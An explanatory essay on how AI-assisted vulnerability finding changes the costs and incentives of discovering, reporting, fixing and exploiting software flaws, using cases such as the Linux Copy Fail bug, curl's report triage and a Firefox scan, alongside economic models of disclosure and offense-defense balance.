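# The cost of finding software vulnerabilities and who gains as it falls

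## How software flaws are found, fixed and exploited

All large programs contain *bugs*, which are mistakes that make a program behave in ways its authors did not intend. Most bugs cause nothing worse than a crash or a wrong result. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use to do something they should not be able to do, such as reading other people's files or taking control of the machine. Someone who finds a vulnerability can report it to the software's maintainers so that they can fix it, or keep it secret and use it.

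Finding vulnerabilities used to take rare skill and a lot of time, and the shortage of people who could do it helped determine which software was attacked. Automated tools eased that shortage over decades, and AI models are now easing it much faster. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse, now says it is trivial for non-experts to find real vulnerabilities or to write convincing reports of ones that do not exist. Fixes are also getting easier to write. Who gains depends on what happens between the day someone writes a flaw and the day the last user is rid of it, a process that involves more people and more waiting than the word "patch" suggests.

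### The life of one flaw

In 2017 a developer changed the cryptography code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The change was meant to make the code more efficient, but it contained a logic error. For nine years, anyone with an ordinary user account on an affected machine could have used that error to become *root*, the administrator who controls everything. The error didn't cause crashes, so users had no reason to complain.

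Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found the flaw in 2026, and Theori named it Copy Fail. According to Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the company's page about the flaw, Lee first suspected from earlier research that this way of handling data might hide a little-explored class of bug. Xint Code, Theori's AI-assisted scanning tool, then scanned the kernel's whole cryptography section in roughly an hour. That hour doesn't include Lee's research or any scans of other code that found nothing. Theori paid for the work and had a commercial reason to, since the same page advertises the tool.

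Other ways of finding flaws distribute the cost differently. *Fuzzing* automatically feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to trigger crashes that reveal flaws, and its main expense is computer time. A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders who privately report vulnerabilities, so the software's owner pays for successful searches and the outsiders bear the cost of failed ones. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Its user pays for hardware and effort but pays the developer nothing. Such a model is available to a maintainer with no budget and also to an attacker whom a commercial provider would have cut off.

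**An attacker may find the flaw first.** An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability against a real system, and a *zero-day* is a vulnerability for which no fix exists yet, or an exploit for one. Neither is rare. In late October 2026, six Linux flaws became public at once, and one came with a working exploit before a fix had been merged into the kernel (Mascellino, 2026, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*). It is unknown whether anyone was using Copy Fail in, say, 2021. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that an old flaw in public code has only gone unrepaired, and private researchers may have known about it for years. How long a flaw stays secret depends on the *rediscovery rate*, the chance per year that a second party independently finds a vulnerability someone already knows.

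### Checking and reporting

A *candidate report* is a suspected vulnerability, submitted by a tool or a person, that nobody has checked yet. It becomes a *confirmed vulnerability* when the software's maintainers, or a competent reviewer, accept it as a security flaw. Copy Fail was easy to confirm because Theori had an exploit that worked on four different versions of Linux.

Most candidates take more work to check. curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data over networks, has more than twenty billion installations, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, keeps a public record of the reports it receives. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, scanned curl and sent the project five findings labelled "confirmed". According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the curl security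 team spent some hours on them and accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

In November Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 more reports. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* lists five as vulnerabilities, 36 as plain bugs, three as not bugs, and one as a report whose suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned of. The project had recently raised its bar for the lowest severity grade, so a looser standard would have confirmed more than five vulnerabilities.

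This is why the sensible unit is the *cost per confirmed vulnerability*, meaning all spending on a search, including failed runs and checking, divided by the number of confirmed vulnerabilities it yields. Suppose a candidate costs *c* to produce and *v* to check, and a fraction *p* of candidates turn out to be real. Each confirmed vulnerability then costs (*c* + *v*) / *p*. In curl's November batch, *p* was one in nine. Even if AI cut *c* to zero, each confirmed vulnerability would still require nine checks. Pesoli and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a check takes half an hour to two hours, so nine checks would take 4.5 to 18 hours of expert time before any repair began. The finder benefits from a lower *c*, but in curl's case the maintainers do the checking.

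Theori reported Copy Fail privately to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. The usual arrangement is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maintainers in confidence and publishes only after they have had time, often 90 days, to release a fix. When Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a serious flaw in curl on 15 September, the maintainers confirmed it within hours and kept the details secret until they released the fixed version on 14 October, two weeks earlier than planned. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report anything below high severity in public, because handling these reports privately was overwhelming the team. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws.

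### Fixing, releasing, installing

Whoever is responsible for a piece of code is normally responsible for fixing it. For the Linux kernel, the security team sorts incoming reports, brings in the responsible developer and gets the fix into the main source code, which Linus Torvalds maintains. "Once it lands in Linus's tree, our role is over," wrote the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*. When asked whether Theori had sent an exploit with its report, Kroah-Hartman could not remember; hundreds, possibly thousands, of other reports had come in since.

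The fix for Copy Fail, which undid the 2017 change, went into the kernel source on 1 April, nine days after the report. **Attackers can also learn about a flaw at this stage, by studying the published fix.** The kernel's source is public, so anyone could compare the code before and after, work out what the old version had allowed, and attack machines still running it. Closed products are harder to study this way, but a determined person can still compare the old and new compiled programs. AI has made this kind of analysis much easier. Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who feed each newly announced curl fix to their models to look for gaps in it and for similar mistakes nearby. Those researchers report what they find, but attackers could use the same method.

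Copy Fail got its *CVE record* on 22 April. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each known vulnerability a unique number, a description and at least one reference. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the list, the non-profit MITRE runs it, and software makers and projects such as curl can assign numbers for their own products. The fix for Copy Fail had been public for three weeks before the flaw got a number, so administrators who relied on the CVE list had nothing to act on during that time.

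Most people get their kernel from a distribution, a packaged version of Linux such as Ubuntu, Debian or Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Its makers must pick up the fix, adapt it to the older kernels they support, test it and release it. Some distributors pay engineers from subscription income, while Debian relies largely on volunteers. The kernel team gives distributors no special warning. After Copy Fail, Openwall (2026), which runs the private mailing list where distributors share early warnings, asked the team for direct notice of the most serious flaws about a week before publication.

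Theori published its findings, including the exploit, on 29 April. It says that it had held the exploit back for a month while distributors prepared, and that the major updates were out. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, a guide from another security company, notes that some major distributions had not yet shipped an update. Users of those distributions therefore faced a public exploit before they had a fix. There was a similar gap in October. The Hacker News reported in *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) that Ubuntu and Red Hat both lacked fixes for a networking flaw that Anthropic says it had exploited.

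Users have to install updates themselves, at their own expense. Fixing a kernel flaw also requires restarting the machine, which for a busy server means planned downtime. On 1 May, two days after publication, CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of *known exploited vulnerabilities*, or KEV, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026). An entry requires a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has used the flaw without the system owner's permission, and a clear remedy. Failed attempts count, but a published demonstration alone does not, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. The listing is therefore good evidence that attackers were trying Copy Fail by 1 May, but it gives little indication of how many got in.

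KEV status affects the legal duties of US federal agencies. A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June sets their patching deadlines according to whether the flaw is in KEV, whether the system is reachable from the public internet, whether an attacker could automate every step, and how much control a successful attack would give. For the most dangerous combinations, agencies have three days and must also look for signs of a break-in, because a fix rarely removes an intruder, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

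*Repair delay* is the time from when maintainers receive a report to when the fix is running on users' machines. For Copy Fail it began on 23 March, and for users whose distributor had shipped no fix by publication on 29 April, it had already lasted 37 days. The *exposure window* is the time during which an attacker knows about a vulnerability and users still run the unfixed software. It opened by 29 April at the latest, when the flaw became public. For an attacker who read the source change carefully it opened on 1 April, and for one who had found the flaw independently it could have opened years earlier. Maintainers can measure repair delay, but defenders can't see when the exposure window opens.

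### Why users cannot see what they run

Security flaws typically have no visible effect, and Copy Fail had none for nine years. Stenberg says AI tools mostly find problems that no curl user has ever run into. Buyers can compare programs for speed or price, but they cannot count the flaws nobody has found, and neither can most sellers.

Users often do not know which software they have. curl's maintainers warn in curl's *CVE-2026-10536* that many applications contain their library without advertising it, and the library is also in phones, cars and televisions. Version numbers do not reliably show whether a flaw has been fixed, because distributors often add a fix to an old version and leave the number looking the same. Distributions may also remain vulnerable after the original developers release a fix. According to curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026), a minor flaw reported on 5 August was fixed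 in a release on 2 September. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* still listed the curl packages in two of Debian's releases as vulnerable when curl's next release was already in testing.

Users are unlikely to pay for software they don't know they are using. In July 2026 curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month so that they could rest, and promised continued support only to paying customers. No company signed up. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users were not worried, but many of them may also not have known they were using curl.

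### Attackers, well-resourced defenders and thinly maintained projects

*Attackers* include criminals, government agencies and the brokers who sell to them. They need only one way in, which need not be a new vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues stress that attackers take the cheapest reliable route, often a stolen password or a deceptive email, so a fall in the cost of finding vulnerabilities changes their behaviour only where it makes a new vulnerability cheaper than those methods.

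*Well-resourced defenders* are companies such as Google and Microsoft, which have paid security staff, their own tools for finding vulnerabilities and, for many products, the ability to send updates directly to users. Their products earn money, so when vulnerability reports increase, they can hire more staff, buy computing time or pay an outside firm to sort the reports.

A *thinly maintained project* is widely used open-source software that one or a few people, often unpaid, look after. curl has twenty billion installations, but its income does not depend on how many there are. The companies that build on free code keep the savings, while maintainers check reports during what Pesoli and colleagues call "nights, weekends, and already-overcommitted maintenance time". Volunteers could refuse this work, since they promise nothing under open-source licences and Stenberg sees no legal duty to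 fix anything. But ignoring a real flaw does not remove it, and if curl declines to give it a CVE number, someone else can. Stenberg and a few colleagues also sell support for curl, and that business depends on the project's reputation.

curl is in fact one of the better-off volunteer projects, with a security team and some paying customers, and in October its key maintainers were still describing themselves as overloaded. The kernel fits neither defender category neatly, since companies employ many of its developers but nobody sells it as a single product. What the categories really track is *repair capacity*, meaning how many reports a project or company can check, fix and release in a given time. Pesoli and colleagues would have whoever runs the search also do the checking and draft the repair before reporting anything, which would move much of the cost back to the party with the money.

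### Equilibrium

Each party's best level of effort depends on what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a pattern of spending on search and repair in which no party would gain by changing its own effort while the others keep theirs the same. When the cost of finding one more vulnerability falls, searches that were not worth paying for become worthwhile, so the parties change their spending until they reach a new equilibrium.

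The eventual balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on *flaw density*, the number of findable vulnerabilities left in a piece of software. Each repair leaves attackers with noticeably less to find if few remain, but makes almost no difference if thousands do. The balance also depends on who can respond as finding flaws gets cheaper. A company can hire people to handle a surge in reports, and an attacker can search more, but a project whose three maintainers have no spare time can do little more than before.

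## What economic theory predicts when searching gets cheaper

A company that finds and repairs a flaw in its own product gains security only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Most people who work in computer security assume that an attacker would have. In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that this assumption was usually false, and that the effort going into finding and publishing flaws might be doing harm. His argument depends on facts about software that cheaper searching could change.

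### Rescorla's argument

When a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw, they tell the vendor, which publishes a description and a fix together. Nobody has used the flaw before then, but afterwards every attacker knows about it, and many users take months to install the fix. The damage done in those months is *P*, for public. If an attacker finds the flaw first, they use it secretly, doing damage *S*, until somebody notices and tells the vendor. The public phase then follows as before, so the total damage is *S* + *P*.

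A researcher who has just found a flaw therefore has a choice. Publishing costs *P* for certain. Keeping quiet costs nothing if nobody else ever finds the flaw, and *S* + *P* if an attacker does. With *R* for the chance that an attacker finds it, publishing reduces the expected damage only when

*R* × (*S* + *P*) > *P*

*R* has to exceed 91 per cent if secret use does a tenth as much damage as the public phase, and 50 per cent if the two do equal damage. Rescorla thought *S* was small because attackers who use a flaw widely get noticed, and he cited an estimate that secret flaws leaked after about a month.

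The maximum value of *R* depends on flaw density. Rescorla assumed that searchers find flaws in random order. If so, the chance that someone rediscovers a particular flaw cannot exceed the share of all flaws that people find while the program is in use. If a program has 2,000 findable flaws and people find 50 of them, that chance is at most 2.5 per cent.

Nobody can count the flaws that remain, but if repairs were using up the supply, discoveries ought to slow down. Rescorla looked for a slowdown in ICAT, a US government index of publicly known vulnerabilities, taking four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline in discoveries as it aged. Sorting 1,391 flaws by the year in which they entered the software gave a clear decline only for those from 1999. Pooling all the flaws did produce a downward curve,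 although pooling exaggerates the decline, since recent programs cannot yet contain old flaws. On that curve half of the flaws come to light in about three years. (The paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another; the fitted numbers work out at 2.8.)

If the pooled curve is right, someone eventually finds every flaw and *R* is 100 per cent. Rescorla argued that even then publishing is not always better, because damage later is preferable to damage now. With future losses discounted at 3 per cent a year, the average loss from keeping quiet is 89 per cent of *S* + *P*, and at 12 per cent a year it is 66 per cent. Publishing is then better only if a flaw does at least 12 per cent more damage when an attacker finds it first than when a researcher does, or 52 per cent more at the higher discount rate.

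Rescorla limited the claim to the routine publication of new examples of familiar kinds of flaw, and accepted that research into new kinds, or into automatic discovery, might well be worthwhile. Much of the argument also doesn't apply to a company that can include a fix in an ordinary update without explaining it, because the public phase may never begin. Open-source projects generally can't do this, because their changes are public.

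### Reversing the premises

Suppose the same program holds 60 findable flaws instead of 2,000, and people again find 50. The ceiling on rediscovery rises to 83 per cent. The security writer Bruce Schneier has described this as the question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense.

Rediscovery can also be common in a program full of flaws if searchers do not look at random. When the paper came out, Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his long experience, the bugs he found were strongly correlated with those other people were likely to find. Rescorla answered that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. The usual example is Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, which went unnoticed for about three years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently within days of each other.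 If searchers search in similar ways, defenders need to remove only the flaws that current methods can reach, however many others remain, and attackers using those methods will then find little. This is the most hopeful argument for defenders who use the same AI models as attackers.

Installing updates faster lowers *P*, the other side of the inequality. If updates reach most machines within days, publishing is worthwhile at a much lower *R*. Rescorla recommended automatic patching for this reason, but warned that *P* would rise again if attackers could quickly build attacks from published fixes, as AI now helps them do.

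Cheaper searching affects *R*, and Rescorla's formula gives an idea of how strongly. The pooled curve implies that someone finds any given flaw with a chance of about 22 per cent a year. If a fall in cost brought ten times as much searching, and discoveries came ten times as fast, the chance would be 92 per cent. The saving from keeping quiet would shrink from between 11 and 34 per cent to between 1 and 5 per cent, so almost any amount of secret damage would justify publishing. But this calculation uses the curve on which flaws run out. If the supply is effectively endless, *R* starts near zero and would stay near zero even if discoveries came ten times as fast.

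### Do flaws run out?

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) returned to that question with better data. ICAT often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, so it could not reliably show when a flaw first appeared. Ozment and Schechter instead used the complete code history of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, to trace each reported flaw to the release that introduced it. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably would not either.

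They counted 140 vulnerabilities over seven and a half years and fifteen releases. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study began, as were at least 61 per cent of the lines in the final release. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the dates estimated that the rate fell from about one every 20 days to one every 42 days, and that people had found 68 per cent of the old flaws by the end. Half of the old flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find. So repair does use up the supply, but slowly: after seven and a half years, roughly a third of the old flaws probably remained in a project famous for its audits.

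Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were searching OpenBSD for vulnerabilities, or how hard, so reports could have fallen simply because researchers lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, ran into a similar problem with the browser maker Mozilla, where the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A count of fixes may therefore track the people available as much as the flaws remaining. Still, the decline has lasted. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found both becoming less vulnerable with age. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code, so new releases keep adding to the stock of vulnerabilities.

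### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rediscovery is hard to measure directly. Few records show different people finding the same vulnerability, because once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit more than one discoverer. Ozment contacted the people named, or read their reports, to check that they had worked separately. Of 182 vulnerabilities with a credited finder between 2002 and 2004, 14 had two or three independent finders.

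Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, applied the same idea to the bug records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, focusing mostly on flaws of high or critical severity. Their first version overcounted because it included flaws that Google's own automatic testing system had reported twice, which the database had marked as duplicates. After they removed these by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points. They still counted flaws found by both Google's system and an outsider, reasoning that an attacker can run a fuzzer too.

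Ablon and Bogart (2017) had a much rarer source for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research institute RAND. A group they did not name gave them data on more than 200 exploits for secret flaws, covering 2002 to 2016. This let them start with flaws that someone was deliberately hiding and check how many became public.

| Study | Flaws | What counts as rediscovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
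| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | Another independent report before the fix | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in Chrome | Report by another party before the fix is public | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 in Android | Same | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | 57 in OpenSSL | Same | 3.5% |
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 secret exploits | Someone else makes the flaw public | 0.9% in 90 days, 5.8% in a year, 40% in 14 years |

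These figures are mostly not comparable. People who report Chrome bugs want credit or a reward, and many run similar tools, so they tend to find whatever those tools find at the time. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original report. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different methods, often reading code by hand instead of running fuzzers.

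The estimates also cover different periods. Ablon and Bogart give a yearly chance of rediscovery. Herr and colleagues give the share of flaws that were reported again before the fix came out. They call this figure annualised, but it leaves out rediscoveries that would have come after the fix. For the period before AI search, any rate from about 6 per cent a year to more than 20 is defensible.

None of the studies observed the most important event, an attacker secretly finding a flaw that somebody else already holds. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a Lawfare article on how the US government decides which flaws to keep secret, makes this point about the RAND figures, which measure how often secret flaws become public rather than how often foreign spies find them. Herr and colleagues mention one piece of evidence about secret overlap. When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits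 belonging to the US National Security Agency, someone else already had one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak. They rightly warn against reading much into that one-in-five rate.

Ablon and Bogart point out that people may rarely find the same flaw either because flaws are plentiful or because they are very hard to find. If flaws are plentiful, cheaper searching leads people to different ones, and repairs hardly help. If flaws are few and hard to find, a better tool leads everybody to the same ones, and the rediscovery rate rises.

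The RAND data also weaken a part of Rescorla's argument that does not depend on density. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery, and a quarter would survive more than 9.5 years, far longer than the one month before a leak in his argument. A holder who uses an exploit rarely and carefully may do little harm in seven years, so *S* does not grow in proportion to time. But if secret use does, say, four times as much damage as the public phase, publishing reduces expected damage once *R* exceeds 20 per cent.

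### Which software is worth attacking

So far the flaws have cost nothing to use. A real attacker has to find one, build a working exploit and reach machines that still run the unfixed software. Suppose a program has *n* installations, the attacker can break into a share *q* of them, and each success brings in *g* dollars on average. If the exploit costs *C* dollars, search included, an attack is worth making when

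*n* × *q* × *g* > *C*

Before AI, *C*, the cost of finding a flaw and building a working exploit, was mostly skilled labour. In the RAND data, the median time to turn a known flaw into a finished exploit was 22 days. At an assumed 1,000 dollars a day, that is 22,000 dollars. Finding the flaw and failed attempts add to this, so 50,000 dollars is a reasonable round number for a moderately hard target. Now suppose *C* falls to 500 dollars, and an attacker can break into 5 per cent of installations and earn 200 dollars from each. Each installation is then worth an average of 10 dollars to the attacker. The programs in this example are invented.

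| Software | Installations | Expected gain | Worth it at $50,000? | Worth it at $500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home router software | 100,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Add-on for mail servers | 8,000 | $80,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Booking system for dentists | 600 | $6,000 | No | Yes |
| One firm's own payroll program (10% chance of $30,000) | 1 | $3,000 | No | Yes |
| Membership system for sports clubs | 120 | $1,200 | No | Yes |
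| Hobby project | 30 | $300 | No | No |

The break-even point drops from 5,000 installations to 50. Widely used software was already worth attacking, so for it the lower cost mainly increases the number of attackers who can afford to try. Small products, and programs that exist in only one place, now become worth attacking too. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has claimed more generally that scarce expert time had protected most software. The dentists' booking system was safe, despite never being well written, because nobody able to break it would have spent a month doing so for 6,000 dollars.

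The hundredfold drop overstates the change, because attackers have costs besides the exploit. They must also run servers, get stolen money out and accept some risk of arrest. If those things cost 2,000 dollars per campaign, the break-even point falls from 52,000 dollars to 2,500, about a twentyfold drop, and attacking the sports clubs is unprofitable again. And if a stolen password for the payroll program costs 300 dollars, the program was a target long before AI models could read its code.

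The booking system's makers can also spend 500 dollars on a search. But an attacker keeps the proceeds of a successful search, while the makers see a return only if customers notice, or if a break-in would have cost them sales. An unpaid maintainer gets almost no return.

### Spending more on both sides

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two AI governance researchers, argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both keep increasing their investment, the growth can favour attackers first and defenders later. Software flaws are a natural example, because the more flaws a side has found, the fewer it has left to find.

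In a simple version, a program has 100 findable flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with the same probability, independently of each other, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses.

- When each side finds 1 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has about one usable flaw on average.
- When each finds 50 per cent, the attacker has 25.
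- When each finds 99 per cent, the attacker is back to about one.

With random searching, finding 50 per cent of a program's flaws takes about 69 times as much effort as finding 1 per cent, and finding 99 per cent takes about 460 times as much. For a program like this, a thousandfold fall in the cost of searching could therefore take the defender past the middle stage, when the attacker has the most usable flaws, while a fiftyfold fall would leave the defender there. If the attacker always searches ten times as much as the defender, the peak rises to about 72 usable flaws, but the number still falls towards zero as both keep spending.

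Much depends on how many flaws the defender can repair. If a project can repair only ten of 100 flaws, the defender's progress stops at ten however cheap searching gets, and saturation benefits the attacker, who ends up with the other 90. A company that can hire people to make repairs keeps moving along the curve, but a project with few maintainers may get stuck near the peak.

The curve also depends on a fixed stock of flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyzes this point mathematically for attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but much of the reasoning carries over to ordinary code. If the set of possible attacks is finite, a defender will eventually cover them all, provided it always has some chance of finding each remaining one, always repairs what it finds and never undoes an earlier repair. If the set keeps growing,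 the defender still eventually covers each particular attack, but some may be uncovered at any given moment. Software under active development is closer to this second case.

Majumdar and Chavan also calculate how much it helps when one repair removes a whole family of related flaws. If every round of testing hits one of *N* flaws at random and a repair removes only that flaw, clearing them all takes on average *N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*) rounds. For 1,000 flaws, that is about 7,500 rounds. If the 1,000 fall into ten equal families and one repair clears a family, it takes about 29 rounds. Rewriting the code that leads to a certain mistake can therefore help far more than another thousand individual patches, provided the flaws share a cause.

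### When to prevent, when to recover and when to deter

The second half of Majumdar and Chavan's paper analyses a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a plan and the other sees it before choosing. The defender moves first, investing in a rate *m* at which it finds and neutralises a flaw before anyone uses it, and a rate *μ* at which it ends a break-in. The attacker observes both rates and decides how much effort *a* to put into searching, at a cost of *c* per unit.

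Then a race begins. Each unit of effort gives the attacker a discovery rate of *r*, so the attacker gets there first with probability *ra* / (*ra* + *m*). A break-in lasts 1/*μ* on average. While it lasts, the attacker gains *v* per unit of time and the defender loses *L*. The attacker stays out if even the first bit of effort is not worth its cost, which happens when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr* / *c*

This is the entry condition again, now including the defender's behaviour. Finding flaws sooner makes the attacker less likely to win the race, and recovering sooner makes winning worth less. These effects multiply, so a defender can make up for slowness at one with speed at the other. If the attacker's cost falls a hundredfold, as in the dentists' example, the product of the two speeds has to rise a hundredfold to keep the attacker out, which a defender could achieve by becoming ten times faster at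 both.

Even when a defender can deter attacks, doing so can cost more than it saves. For a defender that cannot already keep the attacker out, deterrence is the cheapest policy if an extra unit of *m* costs no more than *Lc* / 2*vr*, or if faster recovery is cheap enough. When both are expensive, the defender does best to spend nothing extra and accept some break-ins. At intermediate costs, it should buy some discovery, some recovery or both, and attacks continue.

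Majumdar and Chavan illustrate this with round numbers not fitted to data. They set *v* at 4, *L* at 8 and the starting rates at 1, fix the defender's prices and vary the attacker's cost. When an attack costs 4 or more, the existing defences already keep the attacker out. As the cost falls towards 0.6, the defender should buy enough extra protection to keep deterring attacks. Below that, no sensible defence prevents them. At 0.25 the defender should pay for both discovery and recovery, and at 0.125 for recovery alone. In that last case, being able to buy recovery rather than only discovery cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 units to 0.30 and the defender's total costs from 6.57 to 4.10.

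When attacks become very cheap and the defender's costs stay the same, the defender's best plan in the model is to stop trying to stay ahead of attackers and get good at cleaning up after them. How far that applies to real systems depends on the kind of loss. The model assumes the defender loses more for every hour an intruder stays, which fits a hijacked server or a spy reading email. But someone who copies a customer database in four minutes has done the damage before any response begins. The model also assumes the attacker knows exactly how good the defences are, while real attackers usually have to guess.

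The result changes if the defender's prices fall too. The highest price at which deterrence can be worthwhile, *Lc* / 2*vr* per unit of *m*, falls in proportion to the attacker's cost. If AI makes a unit of *m* cheaper by the same factor, deterrence is worthwhile in exactly the same cases as before. But *m* is the rate of finding *and* neutralising flaws, so its price includes checking reports, writing fixes and getting users to install them. A company that controls its own updates may see most of that price fall along with the cost of searching. For a project like curl, whose maintainers check reports by hand, only the searching part falls.

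The game's single "defender" is often several parties as well. The maintainers of an open-source library can raise *m*, but they do not run the machines that attackers break into, and they bear little of *L*. The companies that run those machines bear the losses. They can buy faster recovery, but that is the only part of the product they control unless they also pay for work on the library.

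## What AI searches have cost per confirmed vulnerability

In spring 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. People have since quoted the cost of finding it as either 50 dollars or 20,000 dollars. Both figures come from the same search, and neither is a cost per confirmed vulnerability.

### The cost formula

Pesoli and colleagues set out the arithmetic in May 2026. They split the cost of a search campaign into five parts:

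- *G*, generating candidate reports, which means model fees plus the computers that build and run the software
- *V*, checking the candidates, reproducing them and throwing out duplicates
- *I*, proving impact, by showing what an attacker could do with the flaw
- *F*, packaging a fix, with tests and an explanation for whoever reviews it
- *T*, the recipient's own work, from setting priorities to releasing the repair

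Suppose a campaign produces *N* candidates, a fraction *p* of them are real vulnerabilities, and an attacker could exploit a fraction *e* of those. The cost per result then depends on whether the buyer wants any real vulnerability or only exploitable ones.

| One of these | Costs |
|---|---|
| Candidate | *G* / *N* |
| Confirmed vulnerability | (*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *p*) |
| Exploitable vulnerability | (*G* + *V* + *I*) / (*N* × *p* × *e*) |
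| Accepted fix | (*G* + *V* + *F* + *T*) / (*N* × *p*) |

For a model, *G* is the number of runs multiplied by the price of the text each run reads and writes, plus the cost of tools. Providers charge by the *token*, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Pesoli and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 5 dollars per million tokens read and 25 dollars per million written. At those prices, a hypothetical but plausible run that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost 12.50 dollars.

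The other four parts are mostly people's time. As in curl's case, every candidate must be checked, but only the confirmed ones are packaged and reviewed. A tool that doubles the number of candidates without finding more real flaws therefore roughly doubles *V*.

The last row of the table understates the cost because it divides by confirmed vulnerabilities, which assumes that maintainers fix every one. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 629 fixes. The cost per known fix was therefore about eight times the cost per report, though the gap will narrow if more fixes arrive.

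### Firefox: 112 reports, 22 vulnerabilities

The best-documented case for working through the table is a two-week search of Firefox with Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to Anthropic, the model reported its first serious flaw after twenty minutes. One researcher reproduced it on a separate machine, and then two colleagues did too. By the time they filed the report with Mozilla, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla's engineers suggested sending everything in bulk without checking each item. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files in all and sent 112 reports.

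Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* counts 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity, and 90 other bugs, which accounts for all 112 reports. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that 19.6 per cent of the reports were vulnerabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of a later model, write that all 112 were true positives. The two statements are compatible because every report described a real fault, but only about one in five described a fault that an attacker could use.

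Anthropic's account gives no price for the search, so Pesoli and colleagues assume that the model and its tools cost between 5,000 and 20,000 dollars. They also assume that an expert takes half an hour to two hours to check each report, at 100 to 250 dollars an hour. Checking 112 reports then adds between 5,600 and 56,000 dollars. At the upper end of both ranges, checking costs almost three times as much as the search.

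The table below applies those assumptions to each denominator. The row for a released fix also includes four hours of packaging and review at the same wages, which is another guess. The row for an exploit also includes the roughly 4,000 dollars in model fees that Anthropic spent on several hundred attempts to turn the flaws into working attacks.

| What one counts | Number | Low estimate | High estimate |
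|---|---|---|---|
| Report sent | 112 | $95 | $679 |
| Confirmed vulnerability | 22 | $482 | $3,455 |
| High-severity vulnerability | 14 | $757 | $5,429 |
| Released fix | 22 | $882 | $4,455 |
| Crude exploit | 2 | $7,300 | $40,000 |

The cost of checking was probably towards the low end. Mozilla says the reports came with minimal test cases, which let its security team confirm each problem quickly, and its engineers began fixing the first ones within hours. Because the reports arrived in bulk, much of *V* fell on Mozilla, which has a paid security team and had asked for the reports.

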